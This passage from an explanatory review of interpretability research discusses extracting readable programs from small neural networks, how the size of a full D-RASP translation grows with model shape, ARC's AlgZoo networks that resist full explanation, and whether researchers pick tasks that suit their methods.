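Another task was to decide whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. The network averages a signal from the opening brackets to estimate the nesting depth, then checks whether the result passes a threshold. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for brackets up to depth 4 also relies on averages. Adding more text lowers such an average, and Gao and colleagues used this to construct long inputs that the network gets wrong.

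People worked out these descriptions, so the experiments don't test an automatic extractor. They still show that readable procedures for bracket and quotation tasks can form in a network that has learned to predict real code. However, a model with so few connections predicts text less well than an ordinary model that uses similar compute. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

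### Writing out a whole model

Huang and colleagues give a short function that counts the lines in a D-RASP translation before pruning. It shows how quickly a complete program would grow.

With four heads in each layer, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer. With 12 heads it grows by a factor of 2 × (12 + 1), or 26. Starting from two variables, a network with 12 layers has 2 × 26¹¹, or about 7 × 10¹⁵, by the time it reaches the last layer. Each head in that layer needs a line for every pair of variables, so the last layer dominates the total:

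12 × (2 × 26¹¹)² ≈ 6.5 × 10³²

The smallest GPT-2 model has this shape. The table applies the same function to other sizes.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Lines before pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 56 |
| 4 | 4 | 16,201,616 |
| 12 | 12 | about 6.5 × 10³² |
| 28 | 24 | about 5 × 10⁹³ |

The last row has the shape of Llama-3B, although the translation wouldn't apply to that model's design without changes.

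These figures don't rule out a short program. Huang and colleagues pruned a 16-million-line program to three lines without writing out the full translation. The relevant length is the number of lines a model needs after pruning, which can't be predicted from the function.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model has a short program, because its training data is so varied. A network that only sorts lists needs one procedure, while a language model learns grammar, facts about the world and many separate skills. A program that answers questions about capital cities has to contain the names of the cities, however cleverly someone writes it. They think language models are more likely to contain short programs for individual tasks.

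Extracting a program from a larger model would also require deciding which inputs belong to the task. The copying program matches its network on lists to be copied, the only inputs that network was built for. In a language model, the heads that copy text also process poems and legal contracts, so a program that is right on one kind of text could be wrong on another. If Nikankin and colleagues are right about arithmetic, the model may not contain a short program for some tasks that have a one-line solution.

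### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

Neural networks can be hard to understand even when they are small. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small RNNs and transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32.

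The networks that ARC studied most are RNNs with only one layer. They read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. For 3, 8, 5, the answer is the third position. A programmer could write a program for this task in a line or two.

| Hidden units | Length of the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
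| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

ARC's demanding standard for understanding requires an explanation to predict a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. This works very well for the smallest network, which takes two inputs. The possible lists form a plane, which the network divides into six regions with a simple linear formula in each. Its answer is always right in four of them. In the other two, the formula should count the two numbers equally, but it counts one about 1 part in 2,048 more than the other, so the network errs in a thin wedge where the numbers are nearly the same. The width of the wedge gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

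The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC can't check them one by one in the largest of the three networks. It looked for meaningful neurons instead, and found roles for five of the 16. One holds the largest number before the latest. Another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. After 3 and 8, for example, they hold 3 and 5. The other three each hold a maximum minus the latest number. One uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, and the other two each leave out one earlier number.

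Such values help because leaving out one number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the maximum. ARC used this idea to design a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima with 99% accuracy. But the design needs 22 hidden neurons, and the trained network has only 16. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to the design.

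This network might look solved by the looser standard of Huang and colleagues, who require a program to agree with the network on 90% of inputs. A program that correctly finds the second-largest number would agree on 95.3%, but it wouldn't describe any of the network's errors or explain how 16 neurons find that number. Someone who wants only a readable summary could reasonably accept the program and reject ARC's standard as too strict.

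A network with few parameters may even be harder to read, because its neurons cannot each have a separate function. Huang and colleagues extracted three lines from a four-layer transformer with far more weights. In his August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described models of this kind as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

ARC argues that the field has spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should expect to first find it fairly easy to explain a model with a few hundred parameters.

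### Whether researchers choose tasks that suit their methods

A sceptic can object that researchers pick tasks their methods are likely to solve, so success on them is weak evidence about anything else. Michaud and colleagues wrote their own task list and dropped tasks their RNNs couldn't learn. Gao and colleagues also designed their tasks by hand. Hayes and colleagues chose TinyStories because its simple text makes patterns easier to isolate.

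Research on pretrained models has a less obvious form of the same problem. Both groups that studied arithmetic tested their explanations mainly on sums the models got right. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of its sums wrong, and an explanation that leaves those out can look better than it is, because ordinary addition matches the model perfectly on correct answers.

The usual defense of small tasks is that researchers need controlled cases to find out whether a method works at all. When an extractor returns a strange program for a language model, it is hard to tell whether the extractor failed or the model is strange. On a small task, researchers can compare the extracted program with a known algorithm or, better still, with the program from which the network was compiled. The attention programs had no such check. In two of the models, deleting a head was often as harmless as replacing it with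 a program, so the result left open whether the programs were right.

This reply justifies using small tasks to catch faulty methods, but not using the share of tasks solved to predict success on larger models, because the tasks aren't a random sample of what those models do. The objection also has less force when the tasks come from someone else. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research on length generalization and reported both successes and failures. ARC went further and published networks that its own methods can't explain. It challenged others to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights as precisely as random testing could with the same amount of computing.
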